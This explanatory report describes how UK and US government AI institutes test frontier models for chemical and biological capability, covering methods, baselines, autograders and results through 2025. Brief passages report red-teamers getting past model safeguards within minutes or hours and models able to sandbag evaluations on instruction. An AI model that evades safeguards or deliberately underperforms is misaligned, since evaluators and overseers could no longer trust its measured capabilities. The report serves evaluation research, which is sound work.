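# What UK and US Government AI Institutes Have Found About the Chemical and Biological Capabilities of Frontier Models

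## Who tests frontier models for chemical and biological risk, and why governments?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test leading AI models. As part of their work on chemical and biological weapons, their staff measure what a model knows about the relevant science and how much practical help it could give someone who wants to misuse it. Neither body is a regulator, and both rely on AI companies for access to models before release. Both have changed their names since their governments announced them in November 2023.

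*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the British institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the institute's founding paper, acknowledges that the term "frontier model" is contested. It also includes some narrow systems, built for a single task, in the institute's scope if their potential for harm is high.

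### The UK institute

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce into a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth recalled in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department employed one AI researcher when he arrived as the taskforce's chair in June 2023. Less than a year later, he had more than 30 technical researchers.

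DSIT named chemistry and biology among the *dual-use* capabilities that the institute's first tests would cover. A dual-use capability can be used for both legitimate work and harm, just as satellite navigation can guide both ambulances and missiles. By February 2024 the institute had narrowed its work on deliberate misuse to two streams, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on cyber attacks. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said it chose areas where the risks were both significant and plausible, and where it had expertise or could find partners who had it. It could not test every model, so it selected models by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

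On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, and his first example was the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a criminal misuse team run with the Home Office. The renaming confirmed the priority of the institute's chemical and biological work, which had already been a priority for a year.

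In July 2026 the UK government broke up DSIT, shared out its functions, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). The Cabinet Office is the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government.

### The US institute

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which the Biden administration announced in the week of the Bletchley summit. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024 US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

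In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing, guard against burdensome regulation of American companies by foreign governments, and assess AI systems from both the United States and rival countries. It was still to test for weapons risks, as Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks and listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

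### Why a government should do the testing

Developers test their own models for chemical and biological risk, but DSIT gave several reasons for a state body to test them too. Companies had no common quality standard for their tests. Most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where outsiders could not verify the results. An external tester would also be free of commercial pressure.

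The argument specific to weapons was that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. A company's chemist can tell whether the chemistry in a model's answer is correct, but it is harder to judge whether the answer would remove an obstacle that has actually held back a weapons programme. Much of the relevant information is classified or held by people who are not allowed to discuss it. UK AISI can draw on the defence and national security community to make that judgement.

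"Only governments" is too strong, given how much testing developers do in the same fields. The founding paper, which was written to justify a new public body, asserts the point without demonstrating it. It is more defensible to say that a government can check a company's judgement against information the company does not have. But the public cannot check the government in turn, because the AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential and aims to publish only a selection of its results.

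The British institute describes itself as a secondary check. It does not license systems or declare them safe, and it takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release one.

### Access by agreement

A *pre-deployment test* is a test of a model before the public can use it. The developer chooses whether to grant access for the test. Early access matters because the developer can still add protections or delay the release.

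The UK's claim to access companies' models for testing goes back to the Bletchley summit, where 11 countries and leading AI companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, reached an understanding on testing. Official accounts differ on what the companies agreed to. One AI Safety Institute progress report says they agreed that governments should test their models before release. Hogarth's report of May 2024 says they agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, which is a weaker commitment.

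That looseness soon caused trouble. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee voiced concern about a Politico story that the institute had failed to get access to some models before their release. Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies and said that the institute had already tested one frontier model before its deployment. Both accounts can be true if some firms gave the institute early access and others did not.

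In April 2024, Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding under which the two countries' institutes would work together on testing, standards and research. The institutes later ran joint pre-deployment tests, including one of OpenAI's o1 that the AI Safety Institute lists among its publications.

*Our 2025 year in review*, by UK AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), reports that the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. By then, the UK government had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each including a commitment to work with the institute, and the institute had a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Beaumont attributes the developers' continued cooperation to the rigour of the tests. This is the institute's view of its own work, though the companies have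 continued to cooperate without being required to.

In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* confirms that the institute again receives major US models before release, and WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports the official explanation that this followed work with the developers and the US government. The British programme therefore needs the companies' consent and, in practice, the US government's tolerance.

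### Legal powers

At the start of December 2026, UK AISI still had no legal power to make companies let it test their models. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

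Ministers had earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. This might not have placed any obligation on developers, because the stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary role, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The committee of 2026 went further, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with powers to demand independent verification and to delay or prohibit a release. Under this proposal, as described in Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the institute would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, and the regulator would enforce those decisions. The MPs noted that a British statute would have limited reach, because American and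 Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction build most of the advanced models.

On 19 October 2026 the UK government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment concerns how AI cyber security incidents occur and how to prevent a repeat, with secondary legislation to follow. Commentators disagree about how far it reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned of very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to make developers test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a much smaller power to gather information after an incident caused by a loss of control over an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision). Neither is a neutral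 guide, since Smith thinks the clause goes too far and Miller, who writes from a security company, thinks the bill does not go far enough. Because the clause is part of a cyber security law, it is unlikely to lead to chemical or biological testing.

The bill had not yet passed at the turn of December, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham used 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* to *ask* AI companies to be transparent and to offer them independent evaluation by the institute.

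In the United States, an October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the federal government. It did not give US AISI the right to run tests itself, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. When US AISI was renamed CAISI that June, it too had only voluntary agreements to work with.

The institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer consents, so a missing result may simply mean that the developer did not grant access. Once an open-weight model is released, a government can test it without permission because anyone can download and run it.

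### What the tests are meant to catch

The worry about AI and weapons is that AI could give novices skills they lack, or help trained scientists work faster or get further than they could alone. These two risks call for different evidence.

For novices, the central idea is *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with only other resources, such as the internet. Suppose 100 people who have never baked try to make sourdough using internet recipes, and 30 produce a decent loaf. Another 100 beginners have both the internet and an AI model, and 45 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift excludes the 30 successes expected from the internet alone, so a model that merely repeats what a search engine finds gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

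Unlike written instructions, a model can coach users by helping them work out what went wrong. In its research before the Bletchley summit, the AI Safety Institute found that web search and language models often gave users broadly the same information, but that in some uses a model's troubleshooting might help beyond what search could offer. It also found that the models of the time were frequently wrong and could leave a novice worse off. Those were 2023 models, and their error rate is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

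Errors hinder an expert less than a novice. A professional baker spots a bad instruction and ignores it, so even an unreliable assistant can save her time or help her with a kind of bread she has never made. Hogarth's May 2024 report discussed a related concern, that AI agents might let a malicious actor do things at a speed, scale or level of competence previously out of reach. People with advanced training are far fewer than novices, but they start much closer to the goal.

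Testers often compare a model with an *expert baseline*, the score that qualified humans reach on the same test. If professional bakers average 70% on a written test about faults in bread and a model scores 80%, the model has beaten the baseline, but this doesn't show that it can help a beginner bake good bread. In an early British study, carried out before the summit, the institute and Trail of Bits, a security company, divided a cyber attack into tasks and compared language models with experts on each one. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. But they had no comparison group of people working without a model, so the conclusion about novices rested on expert judgement. The institutes' chemical and biological tests have to deal with the same difficulty.

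Finally, a model may be able to help and still refuse. *Safeguards* are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Working with Faculty AI in 2023, the institute found that users could get past a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. The institutes therefore study a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. Malicious experts are harder for safeguards to stop, because in a dual-use field their questions can look just like those of a legitimate researcher.

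## How do the institutes measure chemical and biological capability?

UK AISI uses five main kinds of test in chemistry and biology: written questions, long written tasks, tasks with software tools, probing by human specialists, and studies in which people attempt the same work with and without a model. The more realistic tests, such as the studies with people, generally cost more and take longer, so the institute combines them with question sets, which are cheap but artificial. In *Long-Form Tasks*, a December 2024 post on the institute's method, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink wanted tests that resemble real use, produce results policymakers can interpret, and cost little enough to keep up with new releases.

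### Question sets

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but a model can find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a UK AISI post of September 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore favour open-ended questions, which also look more like what people type into a chatbot. The answers are usually 100 to 400 words long.

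By December 2025, UK AISI had two sets of questions, one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge of the field. The institute keeps the questions private to keep sensitive material out of circulation and to make it less likely that a model has been trained on the answers. Outsiders can examine a public set such as LAB-Bench, which the US institute used in the joint tests before release, but a model is more likely to have been trained on its answers.

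The question writers start from a *risk model*, an account of who might cause harm and how, and work out what that person would ask. A question from a layperson might contain a common misconception, while one from a trained scientist might combine two fields. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that writers often wrote exam questions that no real user would ask. Each question comes with guidance on what counts as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The team usually revises both together over two or three rounds of trial answers. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the testers typically collect five answers and average the grades.

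Refusals make a model's score harder to interpret. If a model refuses half the questions and answers the rest correctly, it scores 50% on the whole set but 100% on the questions it attempted. The score on attempted questions is the better guide to the model's knowledge, while the score on the whole set is the better guide to what a user would get from it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often look at both.

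The expert baseline comes from people with PhDs in relevant subjects or professionals UK AISI considers equivalent, such as someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may know less about laboratory technique than a working biologist, so "PhD-level" is a loose description of the group. These experts averaged 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The institute usually reports a model's score relative to theirs, so a model reported as 50% above the biology baseline would have scored only 57%.

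Participants' motivation also affects the human baseline. When the institute paid people a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, some of them typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard. This lowers the human score and makes the model look better by comparison. The testers now prefer people they have worked with for a long time, and before large experiments they ask colleagues to look for ways to earn the money without doing the work.

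Once specialists have written a question set, the institute can run it on every new model with little extra work. But short questions do not test whether a model can plan a long piece of work, and an average score across a whole science can hide unusual strength in one area. Pencharz and colleagues also point out that specialists invent the questions, so nobody knows whether a real user would need the answers to get past an obstacle. UK AISI has tried to address this problem with a subset of questions about common faults in experiments.

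### Long-form tasks

In a long-form task, the model writes step-by-step instructions for reaching a scientific goal. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), about ten times the length of an answer in a question set. A human expert would need several hours to write a perfect answer.

In the published example, which is harmless, the model must explain how to engineer a petunia to resist a pesticide without letting the resistance spread to other plants. It has to choose a suitable approach, put the steps in order and say what to do if something goes wrong.

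Experts write a rubric for each task, with scores from 0 to 10. To earn a score, a plan must meet every requirement for that score and all lower ones. A score below 5 means the plan lacks an essential component and would fail as written. For example, a bread recipe that left out the yeast would score below 5 even if it described the oven well. The institute calls plans that score 5 or more "feasible", and a score of 10 means the plan is almost certain to work.

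This scale gives a low score to a good plan with one early gap. Two plans that omit the same component might both score 2, even if one would have scored 3 and the other 8 with it included. The testers therefore also award partial credits for every useful element, wherever it appears.

They also vary the help the model receives. It may work alone, search the web, or read a set of papers that experts have chosen to approximate a perfect search. In some runs, the model must revise its first answer in response to either stock follow-up questions or criticism from another copy of the same model.

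To check the rubric scores, UK AISI chose some protocols to be tested in a *wet lab*, a laboratory for handling chemicals and biological materials. The tests confirmed that some of the protocols work. UK AISI does not say how many protocols were tested, so the tests do not give an error rate for the rubric.

Writing the rubric takes most of the effort. Experts revise it over several rounds, and little of that work carries over to the next task, so the institute had only a handful of tasks in 2024. Rubric writers can also overlook a sound method, and a model that uses it then gets an undeservedly low score. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledged that a small group of experts had set the feasibility threshold, and that the tasks would benefit from a human baseline.

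UK AISI's image-based tests, which build on the long-form tasks, give better evidence of whether a model could help when the work goes wrong, which a written plan cannot show. Testers give the model a picture and a question a novice might ask, for example about contamination or an instrument reading. They then compare its advice with that of experts, who scored between 42% and 64% on the three tasks. However, the institute chooses the picture, and a real beginner might photograph the wrong thing or fail to notice the problem.

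### Tasks with software tools

Some tests give the model tools and a task to do on a computer. In UK AISI's main published example, the model has to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The model can search the web and run biological software, and it has to find the right pieces of DNA in online databases and assemble them into a correctly formatted file.

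The institute has published results for two versions of the retrieval stage. In the easier version, the model receives the database references, while in the harder one it gets only a general description and must work out what it needs and where to find it. Testing the stages separately shows where a model gets stuck. In 2025, for instance, models could retrieve the pieces but struggled to complete the whole design. The same approach can test software skills that matter to biology. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an October 2026 study of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

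These tasks show whether a model can do the work itself, which a question set cannot. However, testers have to build a secure computing environment and supply suitable tools, and a low score may reflect poor tools as much as a weak model. The model also produces only a computer file, so someone would still have to make the DNA and use it successfully in a laboratory.

### Probing by specialists

In *red-teaming*, subject specialists question a model freely and follow up on its replies, which a fixed test cannot do. If an answer is surprising, they can ask for more detail, change the scenario or check whether the model understands what it wrote. Government specialists can also apply knowledge that they could never put in a published rubric.

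UK AISI also uses red-teaming to test safeguards. Its specialists pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers from the model, and the institute reports how long they take to find a method that works across many requests. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, the institute's May 2024 update on its testing, measured separately whether a model complied with a harmful request and whether its answer was correct. The institute warns that compliance alone may be a poor guide to risk, because a model may comply but give an answer that is inaccurate or that a novice couldn't use.

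Red-teaming needs specialists, who are scarce, and its results depend on which specialists take part, so it is hard to compare two models. Specialists are also poor stand-ins for beginners, who may not know which questions to ask.

### Studies with human participants

A *human uplift study* measures uplift directly by giving one group a model and a control group only the internet. Both groups have the same amount of time, sometimes weeks, to complete the same task. Pencharz and colleagues call this the gold standard. The institute had run several such studies by the end of 2024.

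Participants may be given a written task, such as producing a plan, or a practical one, such as carrying out a laboratory procedure. Written tasks measure whether the model helps people plan, while practical tasks also test their manual skill, judgement and ability to recover from mistakes.

The precision of an uplift estimate depends heavily on group size. In the sourdough example above, the uplift was 15 percentage points, and with 100 people in each group the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −15 to 45 points, and researchers could not tell whether the model helped or hurt.

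These studies are slow and expensive because they need large groups, long tasks and laboratory space, and developers may have released better models by the time the results arrive. Researchers also cannot ask participants to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. They must then judge how well the results apply to building a real weapon, and to someone who, unlike the participants, has a strong motive and perhaps many months to work.

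### How language models grade the answers

A model that answers each of 280 questions five times produces 1,400 answers for one question set. Experts cannot mark them all in a reasonable time, so UK AISI uses a language model as an *autograder*. The autograder receives the question, the experts' guidance and the answer, reasons through them and chooses a grade. Its instructions forbid it to use information from outside the guidance.

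Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen check an autograder for reliability, meaning how far its grades agree with an expert's, and for bias towards or against particular sources of answers. They measure reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic with the formula

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The institute typically sees values between 0.75 and 0.90 on its finished question sets, which is good agreement but still leaves some errors. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts usually grade 50 of its answers for each set, because an autograder that grades weak answers well can misgrade stronger ones.

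Long plans are harder to grade. For long-form tasks, the 2024 method took the median of ten autograder marks for each plan. Two experts then marked five plans per task, chosen at random from those the autograder had rated feasible. In the petunia task, the experts downgraded more than 70% of a small sample. The rubric required the plan to name a particular component, but the autograder often accepted a generic one. The experts applied the rubric strictly, so a lower mark did not always mean that the plan would fail in a laboratory. Still, their marks are a reason to distrust the autograder's result that 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview were feasible.

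Taking the median of ten marks for each plan removes random slips, but if the autograder is too lenient every time, the median will be too lenient as well. Experts check only the plans that passed, so they can catch marks that are too high but not good plans that the autograder wrongly failed.

UK AISI has since worked on telling random errors from consistent ones. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, proposed a statistical model that estimates how much of a score comes from the answer and how much from the grader. In its simplest form, the model places each answer on an underlying scale of quality:

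φ = β₀ + β₁G

Here φ is the answer's position on the scale, β₀ is the average across graders, and G is +1 for the autograder and −1 for a human, so the gap between the two graders is 2β₁. The autograder is stricter than the human if β₁ is clearly negative and more lenient if it is clearly positive. Researchers can add terms for the answer's length, the model that wrote it and the individual question. They can also test whether an autograder gives higher scores to answers from its own model family. The method produces a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when experts have marked only a few answers.

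The worked examples use simulated data, so they show how to find a bias but not how much bias there is in the institute's chemical and biological tests. According to UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, the known biases include a preference for long answers, for certain styles and for the grader's own model family. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen had found no sign of that last preference in their own question sets. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool from the research organisation RAND, adds that graders can be sensitive to the wording of the grading prompt and can make things up, but it also cites evidence that simple rubric-based graders can match or beat more complex ones.

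The US institute has also used language models as graders. In an appendix to their joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how the US team developed such a grader for safeguard tests.

### Why a score can understate ability

A model's score depends partly on *elicitation*, the work testers do to get its best performance. They may write better prompts, provide tools, pick the best of several answers or build a *scaffold*, software that lets the model work through a task in stages. UK AISI's July 2025 post *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If testers skip this work, a determined user may later get better performance from the model than they did.

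Good elicitation takes time because the best techniques differ between models. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen tune the techniques for each model on one group of questions and measure the final score on another, to avoid fitting the method to the test. Before a release, the tuning, the test runs and the expert checks on the autograder all have to fit into the period of access the developer allows, so a short period leaves less time to find the model's best performance.

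UK AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate the upper limit of what models can do. It often cannot *fine-tune* a model (train it further for a particular task), does not give models as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build a custom scaffold. A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. The institute found that some models could sandbag when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously.

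Outside testers now also have guidance on elicitation. NAAIMES (2026), a document from an international network of institutes, covers elicitation experiments and builds on evaluation guidance from NIST, the US institute's parent agency.

UK AISI's work in 2026 showed how much test results can depend on the computing power a model uses during the test. Testers normally cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the cap to between 10 and 1,000 times its usual level on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added data from two sets of cyber tests. The models could summarise their earlier work to save space and could submit new answers after a failed attempt.

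Token budgets had a large effect on results in cyber security. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when given budgets of 10 million tokens or more. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the institute estimated that the leading models could complete, 80% of the time, cyber tasks that would take a skilled human roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to roughly 14 hours. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, so a fixed cap can also make progress look slower than it is.

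None of the seven benchmarks tests chemical or biological misuse, where extra compute would probably help with some tasks more than others. It helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Plasmid design allows some checking of that kind. Written advice allows much less, and on the health benchmark, which uses doctors' rubrics to score open-ended answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Scores did rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, but McFadyen and colleagues found that this was one of the two benchmarks where telling the model whether its last answer was right mattered most. In a laboratory, it may take days to get that feedback from an experiment.

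### Why a score can overstate the risk

Even with correct written instructions, a person has to obtain materials and equipment, carry out each step, notice mistakes and try again. Pencharz and colleagues expect troubleshooting of failed experiments to be a major bottleneck, and they consider it unclear whether success on long-form tasks predicts success in a laboratory. Laboratory checks on selected protocols show that the instructions can work, but not whether a novice could follow them.

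UK AISI tries to measure the most that a highly skilled user could achieve with a model, because techniques that only experts know today may soon be built into ordinary chatbots. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call this a compromise. Ideally, they would repeat the work for each type of user, with only the tools and techniques that user would realistically have. A single score from a carefully tuned system may therefore be a fair estimate for an expert but too high for a beginner.

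Developers also sometimes give UK AISI a version of the model with different safeguards from the public one. If these are weaker, the model may answer questions that the public version would refuse. This helps testers measure what the model knows, but an estimate of what an ordinary user could get from the public version also has to account for refusals and the chance that the user finds a way past them.

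## What have the UK institute's tests shown?

UK AISI has published two main sets of chemical and biological results from its own tests, in May 2024 and December 2025. In the first, most of the models answered specialist questions about as well as people with PhDs. In the second, the best models scored well above PhD holders on written questions and on advice about failed experiments, but they could not complete a longer design task on a computer. All of the models tested came out in October 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released more capable ones.

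### Five models in May 2024

UK AISI's May 2024 update reported tests of five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The models answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions in four areas. The basic biology questions covered textbook material. The advanced biology and advanced chemistry questions required knowledge from particular papers or laboratory experience. The questions on automating biology covered laboratory robots and *cloud laboratories*, which run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet.

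The human experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, and they could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question on chemistry and automation. In advanced biology, 11 experts each answered some of the questions. With so few people, one unusually strong or weak expert could shift the baseline noticeably.

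Most models did about as well as the experts. Green did slightly worse, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p < 0.05). Yellow gave incomplete or partially complete answers more often than the experts did, and the evidence for that difference was much stronger (p < 0.001).

Even so, the result for Yellow depends on the least reliable part of the marking. UK AISI's autograder rarely passed an answer that human graders had failed (less than 1% of the time), but it agreed with them much less about which answers were partially complete. Cohen's kappa, where 1 again means perfect agreement, was 0.52 between the autograder and the humans, and 0.8 among the humans. Yellow may have given less detailed answers than the other models, or the autograder may have marked it down for its style.

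Performance also varied by topic. Purple beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches to problems in advanced biology, combining very specific knowledge with what UK AISI called creativity. When asked about code for laboratory robots, models sometimes made up function names, which would stop the code from running.

UK AISI concluded that people could use these models to obtain expert-level knowledge of biology and chemistry. It did not conclude that anyone could use them to make a weapon, and it did not declare any model "safe" or "unsafe". Its questions mainly tested whether a model could retrieve knowledge, and the institute was still developing longer tasks to test planning.

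### The report of December 2025

UK AISI had tested more than 30 systems by the time it published its Frontier AI Trends report, which concentrates on models released between 2022 and October 2025 and does not name them. The institute calls the results a snapshot, says they may leave out very recent models, and warns readers not to treat them as a forecast. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) is less cautious and describes the report as an authoritative picture of what frontier AI can and cannot do.

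Most of the charts have a line showing the best score any model had achieved so far. This line cannot fall, even if a developer releases a weaker model. The best model may also differ from test to test, so no single model necessarily had all of these abilities.

The dates on the charts are also a little misleading. UK AISI plots each model at its first release date, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later version. If a developer released a model in March and UK AISI tested a version improved in November, the chart would show the November score at March, making the early model look better than it was. UK AISI acknowledges that real progress may therefore have been faster than the charts show.

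### Knowledge questions

Models scored about 40% below the experts on UK AISI's biology questions in 2022, but by 2025 the best models scored 60% above them. According to UK AISI's chart in the PDF edition, the first model to beat the biology experts came in the first quarter of 2024, and the first to beat the chemistry experts came in the third quarter.

These scores can't be read as a continuation of the May 2024 results, because the institute reported the two differently. In May 2024 it gave the proportions of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers in each of four areas. In 2025 it used two question sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, and gave a single score relative to experts for each.

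In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a post that accompanied the report, UK AISI wrote that models had "far surpassed PhD-level expertise" in biology. That is a generous description of a score on a written test. UK AISI acknowledged in the same post that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

### How to read a score relative to experts

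It is easy to misread "60% above experts" as a score close to 100%. The experts averaged 38% on the biology set, and adding 60 gives 98. But the 60% is a proportion of the experts' score, so the correct calculation is

model's score = experts' score × (1 + relative gain) = 38% × 1.6 ≈ 61%.

The best model therefore missed about 39% of the available marks. By the same calculation, the 2022 models, which scored 40% below the experts, earned about 23% of the marks.

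In the 2025 result, the best model scored 61 out of 100 and the experts scored 38. The difference can be accurately described as 23 percentage points, a 60% higher score, or 37% fewer lost marks (39 rather than 62). The 60% figure sounds the most impressive because it divides the 23-point gain by a smaller number, the experts' score of 38.

A low baseline also leaves more room for a large relative gain. If experts average 38%, a perfect model would score 163% above them. If they averaged 80%, a perfect model would score only 25% above them, so no model could score 60% above. The table shows this calculation for the tests for which UK AISI has published an expert score. "Chart only" means that UK AISI plotted the models' results but did not state the best result in the text.

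| Test | Experts' score | Best model relative to experts | Best model's score | A perfect model relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 60% above | about 61% | 163% above |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | chart only | chart only | 108% above |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | almost 90% above | just under 84% | 127% above |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | chart only | chart only | 163% above |
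| Images, bacteriology (first task) | 42% | chart only | chart only | 138% above |
| Images, virology | 48% | chart only | chart only | 108% above |
| Images, bacteriology (second task) | 64% | chart only | chart only | 56% above |

The experts' scores are low partly because UK AISI designed the questions to be difficult. The questions also cover a whole science, so even a well-qualified biologist will face many outside her specialism. The experts' average of 38% is therefore a poor guide to how well specialists would do in their own fields.

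Expert baselines near 40% are common in this kind of testing. On BioLP-Bench, a test of finding errors in biological protocols, experts scored 38.4% and the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 45.1%, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The model's score was 6.7 percentage points, or 17%, higher than the experts'.

A test's format can greatly change the expert baseline. The same report gives a baseline of 79% for the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench on faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that people had to answer in their own words, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A perfect score would be 27% above the expert baseline on the first version and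 138% above it on the second, although the two versions test much the same knowledge.

Chance is unlikely to explain the biology result. UK AISI calculates the uncertainty in a model's score with the standard error,

SEM = s ÷ √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the model's success rates on the individual questions and n is the number of questions. For success rates that average 0.61, s cannot be larger than √(0.61 × 0.39), or about 0.49. With 280 questions, the standard error is then at most about 3 percentage points, far less than the gap of 23.

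This calculation leaves out any error in the experts' own score, which directly affects the relative figure. If a different group of experts had averaged 45%, the same model would have scored 35% above them instead of 60%. Its absolute score of about 61% would not have changed, so that is the safer number to quote.

### Advice on failed experiments

The first model to beat experts at troubleshooting appeared in mid-2024. UK AISI reported that by December 2025, every frontier model it tested could do so. The best model scored just under 84%, almost 90% higher than the biology experts' 44%. UK AISI prints "absolute score 44%" beside this comparison, but that is the experts' score.

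That is well above the score of about 61% on the biology set as a whole. The two results are not independent, however, because the troubleshooting questions are a subset of the same question sets. Together, the results show which parts of the sets the models did better on. If the same model got both of the best biology scores, it must have averaged less than 61% on the other biology questions. UK AISI does not say how many troubleshooting questions there are, and the fewer there are, the less precise the score is.

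OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which also asks how to fix a failed procedure, gave a different result. In August 2025, more than a year after the first model had beaten the experts on UK AISI's questions, every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below both the experts' median of 42% and the 54% they reached by consensus. The two tests use different questions and different experts, and OpenAI's comparison did not include every frontier model. Still, the different results are a good reason to name the test when saying that models "beat experts at troubleshooting".

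The scores support the claim that models wrote better answers than PhD-level experts to prepared questions about troubleshooting experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* went further, reporting that models were significantly more helpful than those experts at troubleshooting. The headline's claim about novices is based on separate studies in which UK AISI gave people a model to work with.

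### Advice from pictures

Models took longer to catch up with experts when the question included a photograph. UK AISI says that until shortly before the report, their advice was far worse than what someone could get from a PhD student in the right kind of laboratory. The first model to beat the experts came out in the second quarter of 2025 and beat them on two of the three tasks.

The institute ran each of these tasks 20 times per model, twice as many times as its other tests. This reduces the effect of random variation in a model's replies, but there are only three tasks. Two concern bacteria and one concerns viruses, so the result is weak evidence of how the models perform in the rest of biology.

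OpenAI found a similar result using 350 unpublished questions on virology experiments, some with images, supplied by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Every model in the comparison scored above the human average of 40%, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest. This agreement makes it less likely that UK AISI's finding comes from an odd choice of images or an unusually weak group of experts.

### Writing protocols

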